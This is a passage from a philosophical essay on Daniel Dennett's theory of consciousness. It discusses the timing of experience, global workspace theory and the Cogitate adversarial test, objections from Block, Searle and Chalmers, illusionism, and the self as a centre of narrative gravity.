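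Michel and Doerig accept that this is possible but think it creates a serious problem for the theory they criticise, which holds that visual experience arises within the sensory areas of the brain, about 100 to 150 milliseconds after a stimulus. Some of the evidence for this timing comes from experiments in which a mask or a magnetic pulse at the right moment stops people from reporting what was on the screen. If people can have clear experiences that they are unable to report even when they try, their failure to report in those experiments does not show that they experienced nothing. A theorist who uses the Orwellian account to save the theory therefore undermines this evidence for it.

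This is the best reason so far to prefer the Stalinesque account, at least for these illusions, and it does not require anyone to observe the moment when consciousness begins. It weakens the fifth step of Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument, because two accounts that fit the same reports can still differ in how well they fit everything else we believe.

The argument from gradual onset is harder to rebut. Thibault and colleagues' results suggest that people either register the stripes or miss them, with little in between. But an all-or-nothing outcome can have a gradual beginning. A snowfall either closes a mountain road or doesn't, and even when it does, there may be no exact minute when the road became impassable.

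## Fame in the brain and the global workspace

If a content becomes conscious gradually, something about it must build up over time, and Dennett later proposed that this is its influence. By the mid-1990s he was describing consciousness as "fame in the brain". In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) admitted that he had changed the image because the multiple drafts model had not given people a vivid enough alternative to the theatre.

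He contrasted fame with television. A television signal has to become a picture on a screen before anyone can watch it, but a person can become famous without going anywhere or turning into anything else. Dennett thought that contents become conscious the way people become famous, "staying right where they are". When a driver sees a red light, cells in the visual parts of her brain register the colour. If this information then affects what she remembers, says and does, she is conscious of the red, and the same cells still carry the information.

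Taken literally, the comparison with fame would bring back the regress of observers, because a famous person is known by many conscious people. Dennett therefore softened it to "clout", or political influence, which a process can have over other processes without their knowing anything. Processes compete for control of the body, and the one with the most clout dominates until a stronger one displaces it. He contrasted the brain, which has no king, with countries where the only way to gain influence is to be known by the king.

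### The novelist and the earthquake

Dennett imagined a man called Jim who has written a brilliant first novel. On Tuesday, *Time* magazine has his picture ready for its cover, Oprah Winfrey has booked him, and his book is in shop windows across the country. On Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody can think about anything else. Jim would have been famous, but he isn't, and he had no special glow on Tuesday that set him apart from other unknown people.

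Dennett used the story to argue that fame consists of people recognising you, talking about you and buying your book, rather than causing them to do so. He thought consciousness likewise consists of its normal effects. It would then be as incoherent to say that a content was conscious for a few milliseconds without these effects as to say that someone was famous for a few minutes without the usual consequences.

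This gives Dennett another argument against the Orwellian account of colour phi. If consciousness is like fame, the stationary red spot that the viewer supposedly saw and forgot resembles Jim, but the spot had enough influence to make her press the button. It had too little to reach her memory or speech. Dennett can say that no fact determines whether this was enough influence for consciousness, just as no fact determines how many readers Jim would have needed to be famous.

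The story shows what follows if consciousness resembles fame, but it gives no reason to think that it does. Many things can happen briefly and leave no trace, such as a match burning for a second in an empty room. Philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness as something distinct from its effects on thought and action will say that a brief pain is more like the match than like fame.

### And then what happens?

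Dennett complained that many theories of consciousness stop once they have identified which brain activity makes a content conscious, without explaining what difference this makes. In 1991 he had called "And then what happens?" the hard question. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) spelled it out: what does a content cause, enable or change once it has entered consciousness?

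In a 1994 experiment, James Debner and Larry Jacoby flashed a word, then showed people its first few letters and asked them to complete these with any *other* word. When the flash was long enough for people to see the word clearly, they could follow the instruction. When it was very short, they tended to use the forbidden word. The word they had missed influenced them, but they could not use it to follow the instruction.

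Dennett thought that, in people, the general answer to the hard question is "Almost anything can happen!" He asked readers to imagine putting a plastic wastebasket over their heads and climbing a rope hand over hand. Most people can imagine this at once, though they have never thought of it before. A captive chimpanzee may know both objects well, but nobody knows whether it could combine them in its imagination. Laboratory experiments hide this freedom because experimenters restrict people to a few simple responses to get clean data.

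The hard question is a useful test for any theory that ties consciousness to a particular brain event. The theory has to explain why that event gives a content such wide influence.

### The global workspace

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, borrowing the idea from artificial intelligence programs in which separate specialised components shared information on a common "blackboard". In Baars's theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a global workspace, which holds very little at a time and broadcasts its contents to all of these systems.

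The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a version of the global workspace theory based on the brain's wiring. In their account, the workspace consists of neurons with long connections, and many of these neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They make content available to systems for memory, evaluation and deliberate action.

A content enters the workspace through *ignition*, a sudden spread of activity that sustains itself. Dehaene's (2026) lecture on the timing of consciousness, *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, gives approximate times for each stage.

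1. In the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, signals sweep forward through the visual areas.
2. From 100 to 200 milliseconds, neighbouring areas exchange signals in local loops.
3. From 200 to 300 milliseconds, higher areas send signals back that strengthen the original activity.
4. From 300 to 600 milliseconds, the activity keeps itself going and other systems can use the information.

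If the third stage fails, the activity dies away and the person does not report seeing the picture. Ignition involves only some of the workspace neurons, and which ones are active determines what the person is conscious of. Dehaene (2026) points out in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* that activity everywhere at once would be an epileptic seizure.

Some of the best evidence for ignition comes from the attentional blink. When people look for two targets in a rapid series, they often miss the second if it comes within about 400 milliseconds of the first. Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene used this effect in 2005 to compare brain responses to words people saw and words they missed. The responses were the same at 96 and 180 milliseconds, then suddenly diverged around 270. People also rated how visible the second word had been, and most ratings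 fell near one end of the scale or the other.

Dennett welcomed the workspace theory as a version of what he had been saying, with one amendment. Some scientists who accepted the theory still supposed that broadcasting a content must set off something further, the experience itself. Dennett wrote that anyone who looked for this additional effect was "surrendering just when victory is at hand". He insisted that a content's being conscious consists in its being globally available, and is not an effect of that availability.

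The amendment doesn't quite fit the story about Jim. His novel was available in most bookshops on Tuesday, and he still wasn't famous. Dennett said in the same paper that consciousness, like fame, requires some of the potential influence to become actual, so by his own standard availability is not enough. This may rarely matter in practice, since a content that ignites the workspace will almost always affect something. But it matters for timing, because a content could become available at a fairly definite moment, while its influence accumulates afterwards and no single effect makes it conscious.

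### A theatre without an inner self

Baars kept the theatre metaphor. In his version, the workspace is the stage, attention is a spotlight, and whatever is in the bright spot is conscious. The audience is a set of unconscious, specialised systems that receive the broadcast, while other unconscious systems work behind the scenes, like a director and a playwright. He told the psychologist Susan Blackmore that this was not the Cartesian theatre because "you don't have a little self sitting in the theatre".

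This is a good defence against the regress. No member of Baars's audience has to understand the whole play, so the members resemble the simpler parts into which Dennett himself divided the inner observer. The workspace also does not need a single location, because its neurons lie in many areas.

But Dehaene's version keeps something like a stage. He expects the prefrontal cortex to contain a group of neurons representing each conscious content, even when a person is only watching and has nothing to report. If consciousness requires this second representation, that is hard to reconcile with Dennett's view that the brain needs to make each discrimination only once. The difficulty remains even if no inner observer looks at the second representation.

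Ignition also looks like a finish line. Dennett and Kinsbourne had faced a similar complaint about their own theory, in which coalitions of brain processes take turns dominating. They acknowledged in *Counting Consciousnesses* (1994) that some critics thought becoming dominant was just another way of entering the theatre.

They answered that a threshold is harmless in itself. Dennett agreed in 2001 that the brain has "important bifurcations or thresholds", after which similar contents can have very different effects. The mistake is to add that a person experiences a content as happening when it crosses the threshold, so that the order of crossings fixes the order of experiences. A threshold with this role acts as the door of the Cartesian theatre, even if the activity that crosses it covers the whole cortex.

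Dehaene avoids this mistake, at least in principle. His lecture on timing opens with a tribute to Dennett, and he cites colour phi as evidence that the brain reconstructs the timing of experience. A single ignition could carry the content "a red spot moved and turned green", even though the events it represents took several hundred milliseconds.

One of Dehaene's own experiments shows why the mistake is tempting. When people have to respond to a tone and then to a letter that follows too soon, they respond slowly to the letter, a delay called the psychological refractory period. In a similar experiment, brain recordings showed that the early response to the second stimulus came on time and only the later activity was late, as if processing had been held up until the workspace was free. The people Dehaene and his colleagues questioned had not noticed the delay. They thought the letter had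 appeared at about the time they finished with the tone, or afterwards.

In this case experienced time seems to follow the time of entry, as it would in a theatre. Dennett could reply that the brain estimated when the letter appeared and had little evidence besides the time of entry. In colour phi it has other evidence, so the time of entry would be only one of several clues to when something happened.

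### Where to draw the line

Dehaene's answer still allows ignition to mark the start of consciousness, even if it doesn't determine how people experience the order of events. Dennett denied that there was any such start, and in *Caveat Emptor* he challenged anyone who disagreed to "show us where and why to draw this line".

The workspace theory has a good answer to "why". Before ignition, a content can influence a person only in limited ways, but afterwards she can report it, remember it and use it to follow an instruction. This is the kind of reason needed to answer Dennett's hard question, and it makes ignition the most serious candidate so far for the property K that Dennett and Kinsbourne asked their critics to justify.

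It is less clear where unconscious processing ends and conscious processing begins. In a 2017 experiment, Sébastien Marti and Dehaene showed people 12 images at a rate of nine per second and asked which one had appeared inside a green frame. Software trained on the brain recordings could detect every image, including those people did not report. At about 170 milliseconds the brain had begun to favour a few likely candidates, to varying degrees. At about 370 milliseconds it fully selected one image, which matched what people reported, even when they were wrong.

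Some late brain activity has more to do with reporting than with seeing, so the later stage is not an obvious place to draw the line. Researchers had treated a large brain wave called the P3b, which begins around 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, as a sign of consciousness. In 2024 Michael Cohen and his colleagues showed people faces that other images partly masked. In some blocks people said whether they had seen a face, and in others they only watched for a green circle. The P3b vanished when they didn't have to report the faces, but an abrupt change in brain activity at 200 to 300 milliseconds remained. Dehaene now accepts that change as a sign of minimal conscious access.

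These differences are large enough to decide between the two accounts of colour phi. The green spot appears 200 milliseconds after the red one. If the brain first responds strongly to the green spot 100 milliseconds later, as in the attentional blink experiment, it registers green about 300 milliseconds after the red spot appears.

If people become conscious of a stimulus after 200 milliseconds, the viewer was conscious of a red spot before her brain had registered the green one, and the Orwellian account is right. If it takes 370 milliseconds, her brain had time to revise the scene first, as the Stalinesque account says. If it takes 270 milliseconds, the margin is only 30 milliseconds, and people differ by more than that. These times come from experiments with words, faces and other pictures, so they can't settle what happens in colour phi. But they show that measuring ignition would answer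 the question only once we had decided which part of the process counts as becoming conscious.

Dennett would say that this decision is arbitrary, because it means choosing how much influence a content needs to count as conscious. His view is plausible while the candidates for the start of consciousness are 170 milliseconds apart and each is associated with different abilities. If researchers found that report, memory and deliberate use all depended on one sharp transition, it would be reasonable to call that transition the start of consciousness. Only questions about the few tens of milliseconds that the transition takes would then have no answer.

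### Testing the workspace against a rival

The largest test of the workspace theory so far compared it with neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On Tononi's theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the relevant network is probably at the back of the cortex. The theory does not require this network to broadcast information to the rest of the brain.

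*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports a test of both theories. The theories' supporters agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams did the research. Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

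Participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few rare targets. The researchers focused on pictures irrelevant to the task, to separate brain activity involved in seeing from activity involved in responding.

| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Mostly at the back, and the front adds nothing | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
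| How long does activity last? | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appears and another when it disappears | At the back, as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex responded when pictures appeared but not when they disappeared, while some sites at the back stayed active throughout |
| Which areas work together? | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | Early and specialised visual areas, continuously | Visual areas did not stay synchronised, and links with the prefrontal cortex appeared only on a second, exploratory measure |

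The workspace theory's clearest failure was its prediction that the prefrontal cortex would respond both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Of 655 electrodes in that region, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed both responses. The same analysis found the pattern at ten sites elsewhere in the brain, so the method could detect it.

The missing burst matters for Dennett because an ignition at every change in experience would have been a good candidate for a finish line, a fixed moment of consciousness. If the participants experienced the picture's disappearance, their experience changed without an ignition in the prefrontal cortex, which rules that candidate out. This is consistent with Dennett's theory, which has no such moment. But a second burst would have been consistent with it too, as one more step in a content's rise to fame, so the result doesn't confirm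 the theory.

Dehaene replied that the second burst was never a core prediction, since it depends on where people direct their attention. He thought the participants had probably been conscious of each picture only briefly before thinking about something else. This is close to Dennett's explanation of the Marilyn wallpaper. But the workspace theorists had agreed beforehand that a missing burst would count against their theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) plans similar tests on monkeys and mice. It no longer attributes to the workspace theory a strong prediction about what happens when a stimulus ends.

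Dehaene and others tested his reply in two experiments, reported in *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*. People responded to sounds that came at the start or end of a picture. The start of a picture slowed their responses, even if they didn't have to respond to the picture, and the slowing did not depend on how long the picture lasted. The end of a picture had a much weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers concluded that people have conscious access to a picture for a short time, which is longer if the picture matters to their task.

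The word "discrete" in the title suggests experiences with definite beginnings and ends, but the experiments measured how long a picture interfered with something else the person was doing, which is a fair measure of clout. Dennett could accept these results. So could a supporter of integrated information theory, who could say that people went on seeing the picture after it had stopped interfering with the sounds.

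The results on content are a bigger problem for Dehaene than for Dennett. People could see which way a face was turned, but the electrodes detected no sign of this in the prefrontal cortex, and the magnetic recordings showed only a weak signal there that might have leaked from other regions. This is what we would expect if visual details become conscious without being copied to the front of the brain. Dehaene answered that the recordings were too coarse, citing studies of monkeys in which prefrontal neurons distinguished 10 to 15 pictures during passive viewing. Dennett would also need evidence that the direction of the face influenced memory or action by some other route, which the experiment did not look for.

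Success for integrated information theory would have been worse for Dennett than success for the workspace theory. If experience depends only on how a network influences itself, a content can be conscious without affecting speech or memory, and Dennett's comparison of consciousness with fame is wrong. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results showed that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. The lack of lasting synchrony is evidence against their view, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where it mattered. The lasting activity at the back of the cortex is weak evidence for their view, because visual neurons can respond selectively even under general anaesthesia.

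Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that experiments like this test any one theory less than they test a type of prediction, which several theories may share. Ferrante and colleagues made a related point. Either side could revise its claims about which brain areas are involved and keep its central idea, be it broadcasting or integrated information.

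The same consortium has run a second experiment that bears more directly on Dennett. Faces and objects appear while people play a difficult video game, and the players often miss them. On a few trials, players are asked half a second later whether they saw anything. The Cogitate Consortium's *Publications* page still listed no results in September 2026, but Dehaene has described some early ones. Brain responses to pictures that people said they had seen began to differ from responses to missed pictures about 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, well before the question.

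If the early results hold up, a person's brain has often settled what she will say before anyone asks her. Dennett could reply that this is a fact about how she would answer if asked, and that being ready to say "I saw it" is not yet fame. But he would find it harder to maintain that the question helped to create the experience she was asked about.

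## The objection that the model leaves out experience

Suppose researchers could use the brain activity of someone playing the video game to predict exactly which pictures she would report, remember and act on. Dennett would say that they had explained her consciousness of those pictures, but many philosophers would object that they had explained everything except what it was like for her to see them. Ned Block, John Searle and David Chalmers gave the best-known versions of this objection, each for a different reason.

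### Access and experience

Block thinks the word "consciousness" covers several different things. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. If you have toothache, the pain you feel is phenomenal consciousness, while access consciousness lets you tell the dentist which tooth hurts.

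In his comment on *Time and the Observer*, Block complained that Dennett and Kinsbourne had assumed without argument that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. He thought the multiple drafts model was at best a theory of access, since it describes contents competing to influence what people think, say and do.

In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) contrasts functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, with physicalists like himself, who identify it with whatever in the brain plays that role. On his view, a machine could make the same information available in the same way as a brain and still lack experience because it lacks the right biology.

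Block, in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, also used the distinction against Dennett's claim that human consciousness is largely a product of culture. Culture affects experience, but Block argued that this does not make experience a cultural construction. Dennett had imagined a lost Bach cantata that happens to begin with the same seven notes as "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer", which we could not hear as Bach's congregation would have. Block replied that culture affects feet too. A lifetime of walking barefoot in the Himalayas produces different feet from a lifetime in high heels, yet nobody concludes that feet are a cultural construction. Access consciousness is not a cultural construction either, since dogs use what they see to guide what they do. Culture supplies sophisticated ideas about the self, but Block thought this too obvious to be worth a theory.

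Dennett called the criticism question-begging because it relied on a distinction he had argued against. Block answered that Dennett still had to say which kind of consciousness culture creates, even if experience turns out to be a form of access. Block seems right about this, but Dennett could say that culture creates only the Joycean machine, the habit of thinking in steps, and keep the rest of the multiple drafts model. This would not answer Block's broader complaint that no theory of access is a theory of experience.

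### The pinched arm

Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, asked readers to pinch their left forearm. The pinch sends signals up the spine to the brain. A few hundred milliseconds later you feel a pain and become disposed to say, if asked, that you felt a pinch. Searle thought that the signals cause the feeling, that the feeling causes the disposition, and that the pain is the feeling. He accused Dennett of keeping the signals and the disposition while denying the feeling, and compared the result to *Hamlet* without the Prince of Denmark.

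Science showed that the sun does not really sink below the horizon, but Searle argued that it could not similarly show that feelings are an illusion.

1. Feelings are among the data that a theory of consciousness has to explain.
2. To show that something is an illusion, we have to separate how it seems from how it is.
3. In the case of conscious experience, the seeming is the reality. If it consciously seems to you that you are in pain, you are in pain.
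4. So nothing could show that feelings are an illusion.

Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books, which had published the review. He thought consciousness would remain a mystery until somebody found a "dead obvious intuition" about it and showed that it was false. His candidate was the conviction that we know what we are talking about when we talk about *that feeling*, which supposedly comes between the pinch and the reaction. Searle answered that the existence of his pain was not an intuition. He thought that neurobiology had refuted people's intuition that a pain in the arm is literally located in the arm, but that this did not show there was no pain.

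In *Popping the Thought Balloon*, the philosopher Dan Lloyd uses an example to explain what is right about Searle's third step. Someone takes a wax apple for a real one until she tries to bite it. The apple then looks different to her, but no later discovery can change the fact that it seemed real a moment earlier.

But Dennett can agree that the apple seemed real and still ask what its seeming real consisted in. Perhaps she simply judged that it was an apple and expected it to be juicy. Dennett and Kinsbourne similarly argued that consciousness need not be all or nothing just because it seems so to everyone. Someone can likewise be certain that she is in pain but wrong about what pain is. She might think that it has an inner quality separate from everything it makes her do, want and believe. Searle would say that she is certain of this very quality. His argument works only if her certainty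 extends to it, and he does not show that it does.

Searle's argument about method was stronger. He thought Dennett went wrong by accepting verificationism and by believing that science must take a third-person point of view. Pains exist only when someone feels them, but it is an objective fact that many people have back pain, and doctors study it with objective methods. So the objectivity of science is no reason to deny that feelings exist.

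### Why does it feel like anything?

Chalmers starts from what a complete science of the brain would explain. He divides the subject into "easy" problems and the "hard problem". The easy problems include how people tell stimuli apart, direct their attention, control their behaviour and report their mental states. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. The easy problems may take a century to solve, but we know what a solution would look like.

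1. Each easy problem asks how the brain performs some function.
2. Describing a mechanism that performs the function solves the problem.
3. Once we have described the mechanisms for all these functions, we can still sensibly ask why performing them feels like anything.
4. So experience needs a further explanation.

In an exchange with Searle, Stevan Harnad asked why, if anxiety is a signal for an animal to be careful, the signal has to be felt "rather than merely transmitted".

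Searle holds that brains cause consciousness and that neurobiologists should find out how. In his exchange of letters with Searle, *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (1997), Chalmers objected that this only states the problem. He wanted a theory of the brain and also a theory of the laws that "bridge brain and consciousness".

Chalmers supports the claim that the question stays open by appealing to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. If zombies are possible, a full description of the brain's functions could be true without anyone feeling anything. Dennett thought that zombies were impossible, and that anything that behaved as we do would be conscious as we are. This did not satisfy Searle, who thought that Dennett had made "conscious" mean no more than what a zombie has. It is easy to imagine a zombie vaguely, but one of the disagreements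 between the two sides is whether anyone has coherently imagined a creature with all of our brain processes and no feelings.

### No second conversion

Dennett's most concrete reply is that the brain doesn't need to decode the signals it gets from the senses. The eyes turn light into trains of electrical pulses, and the ears do the same with sound. Dennett thinks many people tacitly suppose that the brain later converts the pulses back into colours and sounds, or into private equivalents of them, for the person to enjoy. He compared this with a DVD, whose code is a recipe for recreating colours on a screen and is useless without one. The brain's code for colour only has to guide the rest of the brain and the body, so it can stay in code, like the numbers in the colour-by-numbers parrot.

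His argument has three steps.

1. The sense organs convert light, sound and other stimuli into nerve signals.
2. No part of the brain converts these signals back into the original properties or into inner copies of them.
3. So brain activity represents colours and sounds, but it does not contain inner colours and sounds as qualities of its own.

Dennett borrowed an explanation from Richard Power for why so many people believe in such qualities if they do not exist. When we look at the *Mona Lisa*, we can examine both the woman and the paint that depicts her. When we see a real woman, we are aware of her but not of whatever in our brains represents her. Because we are used to pictures, we assume that there must be some inner paint, and we give it the only properties available to us, those of the things we see. Dennett called the result a "theorist's illusion", meaning that it comes from bad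 theory rather than observation.

The argument works well against the idea of inner colours on an inner screen, but few of Dennett's critics hold that idea. Block defends what he calls "mental paint", features of an experience that go beyond what it represents, but he explicitly denies that anything in the head turns red when someone sees red. For him these features may be properties of brain activity, in which case they need no second conversion. Chalmers doesn't need one either, because his laws could connect experiences directly with the pulses.

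Dennett offered Block a compromise, "virtual paint", by analogy with the virtual "glue" in Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX. TeX puts this glue between words, and it stretches or shrinks until the line fits the page. Nothing in the computer is sticky, and the glue is nothing more than what it does. Dennett was happy to accept mental paint if the same was true of it. Block could not agree to this without giving up his objection, because he thinks what an experience is like goes beyond what it does.

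### The Tuned Deck

Dennett also tried to explain why something seems to be left over after science has explained everything the brain does. In *Explaining the "Magic" of Consciousness*, he compared consciousness to stage magic. When a writer told people he was working on a book about magic, they asked whether he meant *real* magic. By this they meant miracles, which don't happen, rather than the conjuring that magicians actually perform. Dennett thought people have the same attitude to consciousness, so as soon as someone explains part of it, they decide that part was never the real thing.

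Dennett gave an example from his own experience. In a museum in North Carolina, he saw a painting of Dresden by Bernardo Bellotto from across the room and took it for a Canaletto. He could have sworn he saw the clothes and carriages of the people on the bridge. When he got closer, the people turned out to be blobs of paint. As with the Marilyn wallpaper, he thought his brain had expected the details without painting them in. A scientist trying to explain a richly detailed inner picture would have been trying to explain something that never existed.

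Dennett compared Chalmers's "hard problem" to a card trick. Ralph Hull, a magician from Ohio, used to show other magicians a trick he called "The Tuned Deck", in which he claimed to find a chosen card by listening to the vibrations of the pack. They never worked out how he did it. Hull was doing several familiar tricks, and whenever his audience took steps to rule one out, he switched to another. The deception lay in the word "The", which made them look for a single secret. Dennett suggested that "the hard problem" might likewise name a collection of easy ones.

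The card trick is a good illustration of how a mystery could survive the explanation of all its parts, but it does not show that consciousness is such a mystery. Hull's friends could have checked a list of his methods against his performances and found nothing left over. With pain, Chalmers says that something is left over and Dennett says that we have miscounted, and the comparison with the trick does not settle who is right. Dennett conceded that he could not prove there was no hard problem, but added that Chalmers could not prove there was one either.

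### An experience that makes no difference

Dennett's remaining reply was to ask what an experience would be if it had no effect on the person who had it. Dennett and Kinsbourne asked how Block could discover which events in the brain are phenomenally conscious. Block could ask people, but they would tell him only what they judged their experiences to be, and he had said that experience is more than a matter of judgement. A woman who watched her own brain on a monitor while she introspected would face the same problem, because she would have to rely on her judgements to match the activity on the screen with her experiences.

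Dennett and Michael Cohen later illustrated the problem with an imaginary operation in which surgeons disconnect the colour-processing part of a patient's brain from everything else but leave it working. The patient says the world looks colourless. On some theories, the isolated region might still have rich experiences of red, but she could never mention, remember or enjoy them, and it is hard to see in what sense they would be hers.

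Block wrote that phenomenal consciousness has a certain "me"-ness. In *A Phenomenal Confusion about Access and Consciousness*, Dennett (2012) asked whether this already makes it a kind of access. Block could answer that feeling a pain differs from being able to do something with it, although this distinction is harder to illustrate than to state.

Blindsight seems to illustrate the objection well. People with damage to the visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly whether an X or an O is there. Dennett thought they differ from people with normal sight mainly in how much information they get. With normal sight you can tell at a glance that the X is orange, in italics and about two inches high, with a grey smudge on one arm. If a patient could report all this about his blind area and still insisted he saw nothing, Dennett would not believe him.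 Block thought a patient could know what was in his blind area without any visual experience of it. But Block's only evidence that real blindsight lacks experience was that patients deny having any, so here he too relied on what people say.

George Sperling's experiments with rows of letters are better evidence for Block's view. Block holds that people consciously saw more letters than they could take in and report, so experience "overflows" access. But people could have reported letters from any row, since the tone that told them which row to report could have picked any of them. The experiments suggest that people experience more than they use, but leave open whether anyone has experiences they *could not* use.

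Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, proposed that researchers find the neural basis of experience in clear cases, where people are confident and nobody has reason to doubt them, and then look for it in cases where people can't report anything. This is a reasonable way to extend a theory beyond the evidence it started from. However, in all the clear cases people have access to their experiences, so researchers can't tell from them which part of the brain activity matters for experience and which for access. A successful theory might justify a guess about the isolated colour region, but no one, including the patient, could check it.

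Dennett's question is hardest for anyone who thinks that experiences have no effects. On that view, a woman in pain would say "It hurts" just as sincerely if she felt nothing, so her saying it is no evidence that she feels something. Searle avoids this problem because he thinks that the feeling causes the report. But accepting that feelings have effects may lead people to give them a special job that the brain's ordinary machinery can't do. In *Conscious vision and the perils of Cartesian materialism*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore denies that consciousness does anything beyond what the underlying brain processes do, and argues that assuming otherwise leads back to Cartesian materialism. Searle and Block can accept her point, because if a pain is a state of the brain, its effects are effects of the brain.

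### Who is fooled?

Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. The British philosopher Keith Frankish gave it that name in 2016, and Dennett endorsed it. Illusionists accept that people are in pain, in the sense of being in a state that they hate, that distracts them and that they want to end. But they deny that the state also has a private, indescribable quality of the kind that seems to create a hard problem. They think introspection misrepresents ordinary brain states as having such qualities, and that science should explain why.

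The obvious objection is that an illusion needs someone to be fooled, and Dennett had spent years arguing that there is no observer inside the head. Dennett raised the problem himself. If we explain a magic show by what the audience thinks it saw, we still seem to be assuming an audience. He answered by dividing the audience's work among parts of the brain that are not conscious, as he had done with the work of the inner observer. He accepted that a good theory would then make a conscious mind look like "an abandoned factory", full of machinery with nobody there to supervise or enjoy it.

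Déjà vu shows how a person could have an illusion without an inner observer. Dennett supposed that part of the brain checks whether incoming signals are familiar. If a signal reaches it by two routes, one slightly slower than the other, the late copy will match the trace that the early one has just left. The checker then signals a match, and the person feels that she has lived through this moment before. A misfire in the checker would produce the same feeling, so she could not tell from it which had happened. In either case she is wrong about her own past, although nothing inside her watched the scene twice. The false signal misleads the whole person by shaping what she goes on to think and say.

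So a system can misjudge its own states without an inner viewer, and the objection fails if it is only about who is fooled. But critics usually also mean that if it *seems* to a woman that she is in pain, she already feels something, so the illusion would itself be an example of what illusionists deny. Illusionists reply that its seeming so consists in her brain representing her as being in pain, together with everything that follows from this. The example of déjà vu cannot settle the dispute, because a false belief about the past may come with a feeling of familiarity, and the two sides disagree about whether that feeling is anything more than further judgements and reactions.

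Chalmers takes illusionism more seriously than Searle does. He agrees that we should explain why people are so convinced that there is a hard problem, and he has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. But he thinks illusionism implies that nobody feels pain, and that we know this is false. Frankish would accept the implication only if "feels pain" includes the private quality. Illusionists still need to explain in detail how the brain produces such a stubborn conviction, and Power's remarks about paint are only a start. If they succeed, their critics will have to explain why we should trust a conviction we would have had whether or not it was true.

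### Experience without a theatre

We can decide whether the brain has a centre without settling this dispute. Searle, who accused Dennett of denying consciousness altogether, also thought it implausible that consciousness had a single location. He pointed out that any organ that might seem essential to it, such as the thalamus, has a twin on the other side of the brain. Descartes had chosen the pineal gland because it had no twin. Searle thought the lack of a single special organ had no bearing on whether people feel pain when pinched.

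Dennett and Kinsbourne suspected that belief in phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, would bring back the Cartesian theatre. Block had suggested that all conscious events might belong to one system, possibly spread around the brain. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought that other parts of the brain would then have to send their results to this system before those results could become conscious. This is a fair criticism of Block's suggestion, but someone who believes in felt experience can instead hold that activity in the visual areas is felt as sight, and activity in the auditory areas as sound, without the results being sent anywhere else.

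In her review of *Consciousness Explained*, Sedivy (1995) gave a general reason why someone can accept the multiple drafts model of the brain without giving up experience. She holds that explaining a person's experience and explaining how the brain works are different kinds of explanation, so Dennett would need a separate argument to get from facts about brain processes to the conclusion that experience lacks the qualities it seems to have.

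The independence holds in the other direction too. An illusionist could discover a centre in the brain, a small region that every decision and report passes through, and still deny that anything in it had a private quality.

Block defended phenomenal consciousness against Dennett for decades, but agreed with him that a person is probably a federation of lesser selves, and called the idea "very interesting and profound". He added that a federation can still be a unity, as the United States is.

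## The self as a centre of narrative gravity

If a person is a federation of lesser selves, we need to explain why she calls herself "I" and why other people treat her as one person. Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, answered that a self is an abstraction, the main character of the story that a person's words and actions add up to. He compared the self to a chair's centre of gravity.

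A chair's centre of gravity is the point around which its weight balances. If you tip the chair until this point is no longer above its base, the chair falls over. The point has a location but no mass or colour, and you wouldn't find it among the pieces if you took the chair apart. It can even be outside the object's material, as with a ring, whose centre of gravity is in the hole.

Even so, centres of gravity are useful. If someone asks why a lamp doesn't fall over, "Because its centre of gravity is so low" is as good an answer as "Because it's nailed to the table". You can move a jug's centre of gravity by pouring out some of the water. If you stick a piece of gum on the handle, the centre jumps to a new place without passing through points in between, which no physical object could do. Dennett also imagined a machine whose centre of gravity followed exactly the same path as one iron atom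 in its crankshaft. Saying that the atom *was* the centre of gravity would still be what Ryle called a category mistake, like looking for the University among the Oxford colleges.

Dennett thought that people make the same mistake when they look for the self in the brain. We make sense of people by treating what each one says and does as the work of a single character with beliefs, wishes and plans, and we do the same for ourselves. The self is that character, and it has only a rough location. If three people are sitting on a park bench, there are three selves in a row, but researchers will never find a cell in the hippocampus that is somebody's self.

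In his story *Where Am I?* (1978), Dennett imagines that surgeons keep his brain in a vat in Houston while his body, linked to it by radio, goes on a dangerous mission. When he looks at the brain through the glass, he tries but fails to believe that he is in the vat. The philosopher Jenann Ismael retells the story in *The Place of Selves in the Natural Order* and points out that we know where every brain and body is throughout. The narrator couldn't work out where he is from any further fact about them. If the self is an abstraction, the question of where he is may have no exact answer.

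### Gilbert, and a mole on Holmes's shoulder

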